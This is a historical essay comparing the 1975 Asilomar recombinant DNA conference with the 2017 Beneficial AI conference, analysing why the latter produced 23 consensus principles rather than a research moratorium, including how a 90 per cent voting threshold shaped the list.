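# Why the 2017 Asilomar AI conference produced principles rather than a research pause

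## The 1975 and 2017 meetings at Asilomar

The Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI was a meeting of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, technology executives and scholars from other fields. It took place from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds, by the sea in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, organised it. The conference's main product was a list of 23 principles on how people should conduct AI research and use the results, now known as the Asilomar AI Principles.

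In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, a new way of combining genetic material. They had already halted some of their own experiments, and they left with rules that set a level of laboratory precaution for each kind of experiment. The 2017 participants did not halt or defer any research, and they did not appoint anyone to check whether AI developers followed the principles.

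### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists create in a laboratory by combining genetic material from two distinct sources, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. They usually then copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar*, a set of slides by the biologist David Baltimore (2017), who helped organise the 1975 meeting, explains how the technique came about. Before 1973 researchers could isolate DNA and cut it with restriction enzymes, proteins that sever the molecule at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which will join to other ends of the same kind. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, one of the Gordon Conferences, that he and Stanley Cohen had used this to join DNA from unrelated sources into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply.

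The audience that found this exciting also began to worry about it. People imagined plasmids that spread by themselves, carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and the two organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter. In it they admitted that nobody had yet established any hazard. Some of the concern was older than the meeting. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of both Asilomar meetings, starts the story in 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium of the human gut. In January 1973 Berg organised a first, smaller discussion of laboratory biohazards, also at Asilomar.

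By Baltimore's account, the Academy was slow to answer Singer and Söll, so Berg called a few people and formed a committee, which the Academy later adopted as its own. In one day of meetings, the group drafted the 1974 letter, which Berg and ten colleagues published in *Science* that July. The letter asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment and called for an international meeting early the next year. This began a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to those experiments, which had no legal force. Baltimore says that everyone honoured it and that nobody knows of a violation outside the Soviet Union. He signed the letter himself, and some violations may have gone undetected, but this is still a remarkable record for a request.

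The conference opened on 24 February 1975 and lasted three and a half days. According to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*, about 150 people attended, mostly scientists from the United States, with company and government representatives and 16 journalists. Baltimore puts the number at about 140, also with 16 reporters. The main question was whether to continue the moratorium. The organisers drafted a statement over the last night, and only a few participants voted against it.

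They concluded that most of the work could go ahead under containment, meaning measures that keep a hazard from escaping. Containment can be physical (the design of the laboratory and the habits of the people in it) or biological (host organisms so weakened that they should not survive outside the laboratory). Experiments with a greater suspected risk required stricter containment, and a few remained off limits.

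This was self-governance, in which the practitioners of a field set their own rules. The scientists had a practical reason to do so. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they did not take the lead, others who knew and cared less about the research would step in, as the legal scholar Alexander Capron recalled to Michigan Public (2025). The rules were purely voluntary only until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds much of American biomedical research, turned the containment scheme into guidelines for the work it funded.

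### The Future of Life Institute and Beneficial AI 2017

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. According to Blue and Hogan, its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. The institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in Puerto Rico on 3–5 January 2015, according to a participant's notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford.

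At the Puerto Rico conference the institute circulated an open letter, which it published a week later with the signatures of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories called for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and a twelve-page document set out what to study. The institute then began to fund research of this kind with grants. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop work, whereas Berg's committee had used its letter to ask colleagues to postpone work that some of them badly wanted to do.

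Those grants shaped the 2017 gathering. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own record of the event, gives the timetable. Grant recipients first reported on their projects at a two-day workshop. The main conference then ran from a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunch on Sunday. Its sessions covered the economics of automation on Friday afternoon, whether and how anyone would build human-level AI on Saturday morning, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on Saturday afternoon, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning. The timetable lists no plenary session on the principles. Participants worked on them in small breakout groups and then answered a survey, and a principle entered the final list only if at least 90 per cent supported it.

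The speakers at the 2017 meeting included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the leading figures in the neural-network methods behind modern AI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, then a year-old research laboratory. Google leaders Eric Schmidt and Larry Page also attended, as did Musk, who was one of the sponsors. Guests from outside the field included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

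The blogger Scott Alexander also attended, and in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) he called the event in part "a coming-out party for AI safety research". He thought the organisers had placed an afternoon on superintelligence between more respectable subjects, such as job losses and biased algorithms, so that prominent researchers could hear other prominent people treat it seriously. He thought this worked very well, but he was much less impressed by the debate over the principles, most of which he considered platitudes. These are one guest's jokey impressions, but another participant's account fits them. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin said his highlights were the people he had met, and Conn replied that most people she had talked to gave a similar answer. If the meeting was mainly useful for making AI safety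 respectable and introducing the people studying it to one another, a list that nearly everyone could support suited that purpose better than a fight over whose research should stop.

### How many people came in 2017

Some accounts put attendance at the 2017 meeting at "more than 100", while Blue and Hogan give a figure of over 1,000. The organisers' own list, which Conn gives under the group photograph, confirms the lower figure. It has 157 entries, covering the people in the picture and those who missed it, with a question mark for one unidentified person. It omits Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, who both appear in the programme. Adding them brings the total to about 160, including the institute's staff.

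The larger number probably comes from confusing attendees with signatories. The institute put the principles online for anyone to sign, and over 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page now lists 5,720 signatories. Blue and Hogan also say that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was conspicuously absent from the conference, but Conn's caption lists her in the seated row. Their wider argument, that the organisers gave the public no part in the process, does not depend on either detail.

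The two meetings were nearly the same length and size, with about 140 to 150 people in 1975 and about 160 in 2017. A difference in scale therefore does not explain their different results.

### How deliberate the echo of 1975 was

Naming a set of rules for a new technology "Asilomar" looks like a plain reference to the biologists. Six months after the AI conference, Baltimore said the word had gone from meaning a conference centre to meaning "a method of decision-making", in which experts decide how to proceed with a new capability. By then, scientists had invoked the 1975 meeting for several other technologies, including gene editing.

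The organisers' own publications from the time say surprisingly little about the 1975 meeting. Conn introduces the 2017 event as a sequel to Puerto Rico and does not mention 1975. The account of the drafting process in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) does not mention it either, and gives the purpose as discerning the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also describes the conference as the next step after Puerto Rico and its open letters, and does not mention recombinant DNA. CSER, whose three co-founders all spoke or sat on panels, described the conference the same way.

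Alexander, one of the guests, did not mention the 1975 precedent either. The first reader to comment on his post did, writing that the 1975 conference had mostly delayed harmless science and expressing some relief that the AI meeting had been an exchange of ideas instead. Lin's interview comes closest to the spirit of the 1975 meeting. He quoted an article by the astronomer Martin Rees, another participant, which said that scientists "should forego experiments that are risky or unethical". But Lin used the line to argue that engineers are morally responsible for what they build, and he did not name an AI experiment that anyone should forgo.

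People in the organisers' circle had studied the 1975 conference closely. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a long case study of it by Katja Grace, who also spoke at the 2017 workshop. The organisers therefore very likely had the 1975 conference in mind when they named the principles.

Quartz's 2023 article *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* says the venue for the 2017 meeting "was picked deliberately", but gives no source. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also treats the choice as meaningful. The venue alone is weak evidence of this, because many institutions around San Francisco Bay used Asilomar for retreats. According to Baltimore, the biologists themselves had booked it largely because an earlier meeting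 on virus safety had been held there.

Blue and Hogan make the most developed case, arguing that the institute drew on the 1975 model as a whole. They cite the invitation-only meeting, the published principles and the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These do resemble the 1975 model, but the order of events doesn't fit a copy. The biologists paused their research before meeting to decide how to resume it, whereas the institute called for a pause six years after its conference. Blue and Hogan themselves note this difference in timing.

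On this evidence, the organisers of the 2017 meeting reused the place and name of the 1975 meeting, probably knowing what the name would suggest. Nothing in their own words indicates that they meant to repeat the 1975 procedure. Nobody seems to have attempted a moratorium, so it would be unfair to describe Beneficial AI 2017 as a failed attempt at one. The remaining question is why nobody tried, when the meeting included so many influential researchers and several of them thought that AI might one day threaten human survival.

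One possible explanation is that AI research in January 2017 offered nothing specific to pause. Berg's committee could describe the plasmids it did not want anyone to build, because they relied on a technique that already worked. An AI researcher who feared superintelligence was worried about a machine that did not exist, and may have had no particular experiment to propose pausing.

The alternative explanation is that Beneficial AI 2017 was a weaker form of self-governance than the 1975 conference. Its participants may have had less power to bind their field, or less desire to. In that case, they would have produced broad principles even if someone had identified a dangerous experiment.

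The two accounts imply different later outcomes. If the only obstacle was the lack of a target, AI developers should have become willing to pause once the dangers grew specific. If the weakness was in self-governance, a clearer danger would not have been enough to stop them. Both explanations can be true, since a group may lack both a target and the means to act on one.

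## What each meeting was asked to decide

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had stopped their research seven months earlier, and at the conference they had to decide whether and how to start again. Comparisons with the AI meeting tend to treat the two as the same kind of event, which can give the impression that the biologists decided to stop at the conference. The New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) says that AI researchers held "a similar discussion" in the same town as the geneticists of 1975. *On Asilomars*, a Stanford Law School blog post, treats a call for a moratorium as part of what makes an event an "Asilomar".

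### The experiment that Berg gave up

The monkey virus in Berg's experiment was SV40, which can cause tumours in laboratory animals. His laboratory joined SV40 DNA to the DNA of lambda phage, a virus that injects its DNA into bacteria, which then make many copies of it. Berg wanted copies of his hybrid for later experiments, so he planned to have the phage carry the SV40 genes into *E. coli*, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

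The fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might end up in someone's gut. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns with Berg. Berg discussed the hazards with colleagues and friends, decided not to go ahead with the experiment, and was open about his decision.

Cohen and Boyer's method made recombinant DNA experiments much easier, and other laboratories began to ask for their plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of those requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had dropped two years before. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine. In April 1974 he held the committee meeting at MIT that produced the 1974 letter. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* lists seven scientists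 from his 1973 biohazards meeting as taking part, among them Baltimore and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

In their 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues made four recommendations. The first, which they called the most important, was that scientists everywhere join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment.

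Type 1 covered new self-copying plasmids that might give bacterial strains antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they had lacked. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.

Type 2 experiments would link DNA from any animal virus, cancer-causing or not, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus. Berg's abandoned experiment was of this type. The signatories thought that such molecules might spread more easily to the bacteria inside people and possibly make cancer more common.

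The second recommendation covered a larger body of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids or phages. Many animal cells contain sequences in common with certain tumour viruses, so the signatories wanted scientists to weigh these experiments carefully and not undertake them "lightly", but they did not ask anyone to stop. Some of them were already doing this work. The letter cites experiments in which Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness had put frog or fruit-fly DNA into plasmids or phages.

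Later accounts often overstate what the July 1974 letter asked biologists to defer. The National Library of Medicine and Blue and Hogan both describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, and Grace says that it delayed three types of experiment. The letter defers two types and advises caution about a third. It was specific enough that a biologist could work out fairly quickly whether a planned experiment was on the list.

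In the third recommendation, the signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee that would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to stop the molecules from spreading and write guidelines for researchers. In the fourth, they requested the meeting that became the 1975 conference.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that following their advice would mean postponing or perhaps abandoning some worthwhile experiments. They were less clear about when the deferral should end. Near the top of the letter, they wrote that it should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to prevent spread. By the last paragraph, it was enough that someone had attempted an evaluation and reached "some resolution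 of the outstanding questions". Neither version gives a date or names a person to decide whether the condition has been met. In practice, the planned conference provided both a date and a group to decide.

### Eleven signatories and no vote

Molecular biologists as a body never voted on the moratorium. The only vote before it was at the Gordon Conference, to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The resulting letter, which Baltimore reproduces, left a great deal to a study committee, suggesting that it might recommend "specific actions or guidelines, should that seem appropriate".

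Berg's group used the discretion it had been given to call for a moratorium. The eleven signatories wrote that they were acting on behalf of the Assembly of Life Sciences, a division of the Academy's National Research Council, and with its endorsement. This very small group therefore had an official mandate, and it included the two inventors of the technique, who were asking others to accept limits that would also apply to their own laboratories.

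Many scientists protested the halt but observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Watson soon turned firmly against the letter he had signed, and Cohen and Boyer also came to criticise the process, as Grace notes. It is unclear whether the whole field would have approved the letter in a ballot, but Berg's committee did not need to hold one.

Such a request had little precedent. The closest example Time magazine offered was from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Those physicists wanted to limit what others could read, whereas Berg's committee wanted to prevent certain experiments altogether.

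### The question before the 1975 conference

By February 1975 the biologists had a halt in force, a loose condition for ending it, and a meeting at which they could end it. In the 1975 statement, which Baltimore also reproduces, the organisers wrote that the participants had to decide whether the "pause in certain aspects of research" should end and, if so, how the work could proceed with minimal risk to laboratory workers, the public, and animals and plants.

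The organisers kept the agenda close to that question. They left the genetic alteration of human beings and biological warfare for another time, and experts wrote papers in advance to give the participants something definite to discuss. Grace reports that the organisers covered the promise of the new methods as well as the dangers, partly because they expected a meeting about risk alone to bore scientists.

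If the participants in the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA had failed to agree, the deferred experiments would have stayed deferred, or laboratories would have gradually abandoned the moratorium. Few of them can have wanted either outcome, because the technique might answer questions that biologists had thought out of reach and had obvious uses in medicine and industry. Broad principles would not have helped much. Scientists with postponed experiments needed to know whether they could go ahead and under what precautions, and the meeting's containment scheme specified both.

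### The 2017 brief

The organisers of Beneficial AI 2017 wanted to learn whether the AI community had a shared vision, and they did so by collecting opinions. None of the attendees had an experiment on hold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers first reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then condensed the list into draft principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles, and they revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar the breakout groups added several principles, reworded others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle, which went to the final survey.

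In his interview with Conn, Lin compared this to a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published their own proposals, and Lin thought the field needed someone to consolidate them. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him telling Gizmodo that the meeting was a "standard-setting exercise" in a field without a cohesive identity. The organisers used softer language. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter that the groups had discussed which basic principles "we could all agree on", and it hoped the result would provide "aspirational goals".

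This method favoured ideas that were already common. A call to halt some kind of AI research would have had to appear in several of the earlier reports to count as an area of overlap. But the organisers invited additions in the survey and again in the small groups, which did add principles, so a participant who wanted a pause had at least two chances to propose one.

### Whether anyone proposed a pause in 2017

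A search of records from the 2017 Asilomar conference found no proposal to halt or defer any AI research. It covered the full conference and workshop programme, the final principles, Bostrom's slides, part of Krakovna's slides, a partial transcript of the main panel on superintelligence, and the accounts by Alexander and Lin. It did not cover the pre-conference drafts, the survey answers, most of the slides or the video recordings.

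Some of the discussion is hard to recover because the conference had a confidentiality rule, and Conn posted talks only with the speaker's approval. According to Slate Star Codex, the organisers also discouraged guests from reporting who had said what. Someone may have suggested a moratorium informally and found no support, but the evidence rules out any such proposal having reached the timetable or the final list.

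A research pause could naturally have come up in several sessions. At the workshop before the main conference, one panel discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Another, a "red team" that included Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of work on AI risk, discussed what could go wrong with human-level AI and how to avoid it. On the Saturday of the main conference, a panel on what could be done now to improve the chances of a good outcome was headed "Technical research agenda", which framed the answer as more research of a particular kind.

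The governance projects the institute was funding did not include a pause either. Krakovna (2017) summarised four of them in her talk. Two concerned autonomous weapons, one on what meaningful human control over them would require and the other on who is responsible for what they do. The third was a summit on job automation. In the fourth, Bostrom was working out what good policy for the transition to machine intelligence should achieve.

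Bostrom's own talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017), came closer to the subject. It was about how openly AI developers should share their work. Openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the nearest follower, which makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom suggested that the gap might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and nothing if they shared everything.

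It also leaves the leader with no time to spare, and Bostrom listed conditions under which that would be disastrous. Making an AI system safe might take significant extra work after the system is otherwise complete. Or a safe system might at first perform worse than an unsafe one, so a less careful rival could overtake the leader. He also raised the possibility that some future technology would allow any small, competent group to destroy the world, which would make sharing it widely fatal. He therefore wanted leading groups to eventually develop the ability to withhold their science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and to coordinate or pool their research, but he advised "openness for now".

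He returned to the point in the panel discussion, which is roughly transcribed in Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. Bostrom said the speed of AI progress was hard to change because such big forces were pushing on it. He thought the better hope was that whoever got to superintelligence first would have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition. Hassabis suggested that the most capable developers might agree on safety procedures, or agree that verifying their systems would take three years and that they should wait. He thought this would be good.

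Hassabis's suggestion is the closest thing to a deferral in the record. Three years is a long time to hold back a finished system, but the suggestion applied to systems that nobody had yet built. Asked what to work on now, he named coordination, particularly how to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who also attended, later quoted the same remark in a talk to AI researchers (Dafoe, *Governing the AI Revolution*).

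Others at the meeting shared the worry about racing. According to Slate Star Codex, some of the lawyers and political scientists reasoned that two teams equally close to superintelligence would probably both skip safety testing if the first to finish stood to gain enormously. They concluded that this called for national regulation and international cooperation. The guests, mostly Americans and Europeans, then realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil, the Google futurist, also thought that a slow transition might be better than a fast one, according to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017). The same article lists all 23 principles, none of which defers any research.

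Several participants wanted AI development to slow down just before superintelligence, and they mostly discussed how to make that slowdown possible. Berg's committee, by contrast, had been dealing with experiments that laboratories were planning that year.

### How much the starting point explains

The starting points explain much of the difference between the two meetings' results. The 1975 participants began with a list of postponed experiments and had to decide what should happen to them, so their answer was bound to be fairly specific. The 2017 participants began with a list of opinions and were asked to say which ones they shared, which they did. It is a little unfair to call the 23 principles vague by comparison with the 1975 containment rules, since the 2017 organisers had not set out to write rules for particular experiments.

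The starting points do much less to explain why no halt on AI research was already in place when the conference began. In biology, one small committee had called for a halt after a day of meetings. Nothing in the 2017 procedure prevented a dozen prominent AI researchers from doing the same before or during the conference. The Future of Life Institute also knew how to publicise such an appeal, having produced two open letters after its 2015 conference that, by its own count, drew tens of thousands of supporters.

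Biologists discussed hazards at two meetings in 1973, Berg's first Asilomar meeting and the Gordon Conference, when no moratorium was in force. Neither meeting started one, since the National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 moratorium as the first in the history of science. Two meetings are limited evidence, but they suggest that worried scientists do not usually halt research when they meet with no moratorium in force. The AI researchers of 2017 behaved much as these biologists had.

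The 1974 committee may be a better comparison than the 1975 conference for explaining why AI research did not pause. The committee had a specific experiment to consider, which its chairman had already given up and which it knew other laboratories intended to do. It also had a mandate, because the scientists at the Gordon Conference had voted to ask the Academy for a body that could recommend action. The moratorium began thirteen months after that vote. The participants in Beneficial AI 2017 did not request such a body in their principles.

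## How the 90 per cent threshold selected the principles

The 90 per cent threshold allowed just over a tenth of the participants to keep any principle they disliked off the 2017 list. A call for a research pause would have had great difficulty reaching 90 per cent. There is no sign that anyone put one to the vote, but the threshold helps explain why the principles that passed contain so few specific demands.

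### From the long list to the final survey

The final survey came after several earlier rounds of selection. The Future of Life Institute took a long list of proposals from existing reports, and some of them may have been demanding. But the organisers condensed the list by looking for overlaps, and an overlap is usually less specific than the proposals behind it. Suppose one report recommended that outside inspectors test an AI system before release, and another recommended that the developer test it afterwards. The two would overlap only on the need for testing, and not on who should do it or when, which are the details that would burden a developer.

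The attendees' own additions did not have to pass this filter, though the organisers decided how to include the survey suggestions in the revised list. When the breakout groups produced competing versions of a principle, the organisers asked all the attendees how much they supported each one. This was a fair way to settle a dispute about wording, but a version that left out a demanding condition had a better chance of reaching 90 per cent than one that included it.

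The groups had little time to discuss the principles. Conn's timetable lists one two-hour breakout session on the Friday and one on the Saturday, and two participants remembered discussing the principles over lunch. Even a group that spent both sessions entirely on the principles would have had about ten minutes for each of the 23, and the draft list may well have been longer. Ten minutes is enough to soften a sentence but hardly enough to work out a rule and its exceptions.

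The institute's account does not include the number of candidate principles, how many of them failed or changed, or how many people answered the final survey. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how widely the participants agreed. If the organisers began the final survey with 25 candidates and dropped two, the participants agreed about nearly everything put to them, but if they began with 60, the published list is the uncontroversial part of a much more divided set of opinions.

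It is also unclear whether the 90 per cent was a share of everyone at the conference or only of those who replied. If all of the roughly 160 attendees replied, a principle needed 144 supporters and 17 people could block it. If only 100 replied and the organisers ignored the rest, 11 people could block it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The vote in this example is invented, since the institute has not published the real ones. The 150 voters fall into three groups. Group A has 60 academics who mostly worry about present-day problems such as job losses, Group B has 50 people from AI companies, and Group C has 40 people who mainly fear superintelligence. A principle needs 135 votes, so any 16 people can block it.

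The voters consider two clauses about AI systems that can improve themselves. One calls for a pause in research on such systems, and the other calls for "strict safety and control measures". That phrase comes from the real principle on recursive self-improvement, which the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) quotes in full.

| Group | Voters | Support a pause | Support "strict safety and control measures" |
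|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 (40%) | 57 (95%) |
| B | 50 | 15 (30%) | 45 (90%) |
| C | 40 | 36 (90%) | 40 (100%) |
| Total | 150 | 75 (50%) | 142 (95%) |

The pause gets 75 of 150 votes and fails by 60, while the other clause passes with seven to spare. The 90 per cent threshold isn't really why the pause fails here, because 75 votes would not be a majority either. Suppose instead that support for a pause were 70 per cent in Group A, 60 per cent in Group B and 95 per cent in Group C. It would then get 42, 30 and 38 votes, or 110 in all, enough to pass a two-thirds rule by ten votes but still too few for the 90 per cent rule.

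The threshold also gives each group something close to a veto. Even if everyone else votes yes, a clause fails when more than 15 members of any one group oppose it. It therefore needs at least 75 per cent support in Group A, 70 per cent in Group B and 62.5 per cent in Group C. Strong enthusiasm in one group cannot make up for reluctance in another, which is a serious problem for a measure such as a pause in AI research, whose burden would fall mostly on one group.

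The second clause does well because voters can support it without agreeing on what it means. A member of Group A may take "strict" measures to mean thorough testing, a member of Group B the procedures her company already has, and a member of Group C a halt until someone has proved the system safe. All three count as supporters in the survey. If the organisers replaced the phrase with the Group C member's interpretation, they would be back to the pause clause and its 75 votes.

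If voters give an ambiguous clause the reading they like best, everyone who accepts at least one of its readings will support it. That is at least as many people as accept its most popular reading, and often many more. Making the clause more precise can only reduce its support.

This depends on voters reading the text generously. A suspicious voter might assume the worst reading and vote no, and ambiguity would then lose support. People have more reason to be suspicious when someone is about to apply the text to them. If an inspector were going to enforce "strict safety and control measures" the following month, Group B would want to know exactly what the inspector would look for. Nobody was going to enforce the 2017 principles, so participants could read them generously at little risk.

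The participants also gave their opinion of each principle separately, which left little room for bargaining. In a negotiation, one group might accept a narrow pause in return for a promise that governments would not regulate ordinary products. In the survey, participants would have judged each half of that deal on its own, and both would probably have fallen short of 90 per cent.

### How signatories read the same sentences

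The best evidence that something like this happened comes from interviews in which participants explained what they thought of particular principles. The institute interviewed mostly people who had signed, so the interviews provide little evidence about those who voted against a principle, but they do show how much doubt a supporter could have.

The Capability Caution principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, given the lack of consensus. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as any scientist would. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to him to imply that AI might very soon become generally more intelligent than people, and that this was an urgent worry. He thought this worry distracted from job losses and terrorists' misuse of AI. Roman Yampolskiy,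 who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, drew nearly the opposite lesson. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that researchers should assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and "prepare accordingly".

Yampolskiy and Weld both signed. The principle's wording allowed each of them to keep his own view. If it had told researchers to make preparing for superintelligence a priority, Yampolskiy would presumably have been pleased, but Weld would have had a good reason to refuse.

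Weld had the same trouble with the principle that planning for AI risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. "How could I disagree?" he said, but it made him uneasy because it seemed to imply a significant chance that AI could threaten human existence. He complained that the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons had no "operational form", since each side can blame the other. He also noted that many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides. He had been "a little bit torn" about signing, partly over wording and partly because the list gave important and minor principles equal weight. He signed because he thought its spirit was right.

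In his interview with Conn, Patrick Lin asked who could object to the principle on safety, but he saw a difficulty in asking for precautions "commensurate" with a risk. One person might judge a risk by its probability, another by the damage it would do, and a third by multiplying the two. These methods can differ greatly for an extremely unlikely catastrophe, so two people who support the principle may disagree completely about how much to spend on preventing it.

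Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped organise the conference, remembered the lunchtime discussions as fairly easy. His group modified some principles but responded to most with "well of course this sounds good", he told Conn (2017) in *Bart Selman Interview*. Scott Alexander, by contrast, described in his Slate Star Codex post watching "a bunch of geniuses debate generic platitudes", and compared them to people in a sensory deprivation tank who start to hallucinate because they have nothing to look at. Friends at other tables told him of reactions ranging from eye-rolling to strong emotion, and his girlfriend said that people at some tables did everything short of coming to blows.

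Participants may have fought over platitudes because they were arguing about what a sentence would be taken to imply, as Weld was, though hardly anyone disputed its literal meaning. The fights suggest that they disagreed about more than the final list shows. Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious before consensus emerged. A 90 per cent rule can produce a list that looks harmonious despite such disagreement, because it excludes anything that stays contentious.

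Alexander's own table was calmer, thanks to a moderator he described as a Harvard philosophy professor. This was probably the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, whom one of Alexander's readers identified from the participant list. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), Greene described the task as making the principles general enough to allow some kind of agreement but not "completely empty", and he defended their "wiggle room for interpretation". He thought a good principle names two or more things that people must balance, such as making a system safe and accepting that nobody can rule out every failure.

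At least one organiser, Anthony Aguirre, also saw the looseness as an advantage. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the principle on "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. The voting rule therefore does not fully explain the vagueness, which some of the people involved thought suited such an early stage.

### The last morning in 1975

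The biologists also wanted broad agreement, and they had only one morning to find it. Working groups had already done much of the drafting, in reports on different kinds of experiment that left room for dissent. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), the group on animal viruses produced two pages. All but one of its members signed the first, which would have let most of the work go ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. The second was a minority report by Andrew Lewis, who wanted scientists to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, everyone in the group signed an amended report that supported biological as well as physical containment. A single opponent would have made almost no difference in the 2017 survey.

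On the last night, the five organisers (Berg, Baltimore, Maxine Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin) wrote a provisional statement in six sections. Every participant had a copy when the final session opened at 8.30 the next morning, 27 February, and Berg had to finish by noon. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg said he would prefer a less formal way of finding consensus.

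Brenner soon forced a vote anyway on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus on a show of hands. The participants also broadly accepted that some experiments should go ahead and some should not. The discussion became much harder when it turned to containment levels for particular experiments. People tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's statement. Berg took polls when he thought they would help.

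As the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked for those in favour of the document as a provisional statement. Stanley Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. When Berg asked for those against, one observer counted about four hands. Fredrickson names five opponents: Cohen, James Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and the scientists Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, who later said they had also voted no.

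The 1975 statement would have passed the 2017 threshold unless quite a few participants abstained. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 from the news media, somewhat more than the 16 reporters in other accounts. That leaves 134 possible voters. Five opponents would be less than 4 per cent of them, and a 90 per cent rule would have tolerated 13. Nobody recorded the abstentions, so the true level of support may have been lower.

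The biologists' vote counts against any simple claim that a high threshold produces vague principles. They approved a document with different precautions for different experiments, probably by more than 90 per cent. Brenner's sentence, which won easily, supports the claim, because "appropriate safeguards" is about as loose as "strict safety and control measures". But the biologists also had a document that specified the safeguards, and they voted on that document as a whole.

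A vote on the whole text let people accept details they disliked. A virologist might have thought the containment level for his own experiment absurdly high, but rejecting the statement would have left the moratorium in place and kept him from doing the experiment at all. In 2017 a participant could reject a principle and go back to work as before. Judging by the arguments that morning, if the biologists had needed 90 per cent for each containment level separately, they might have published something like Brenner's sentence.

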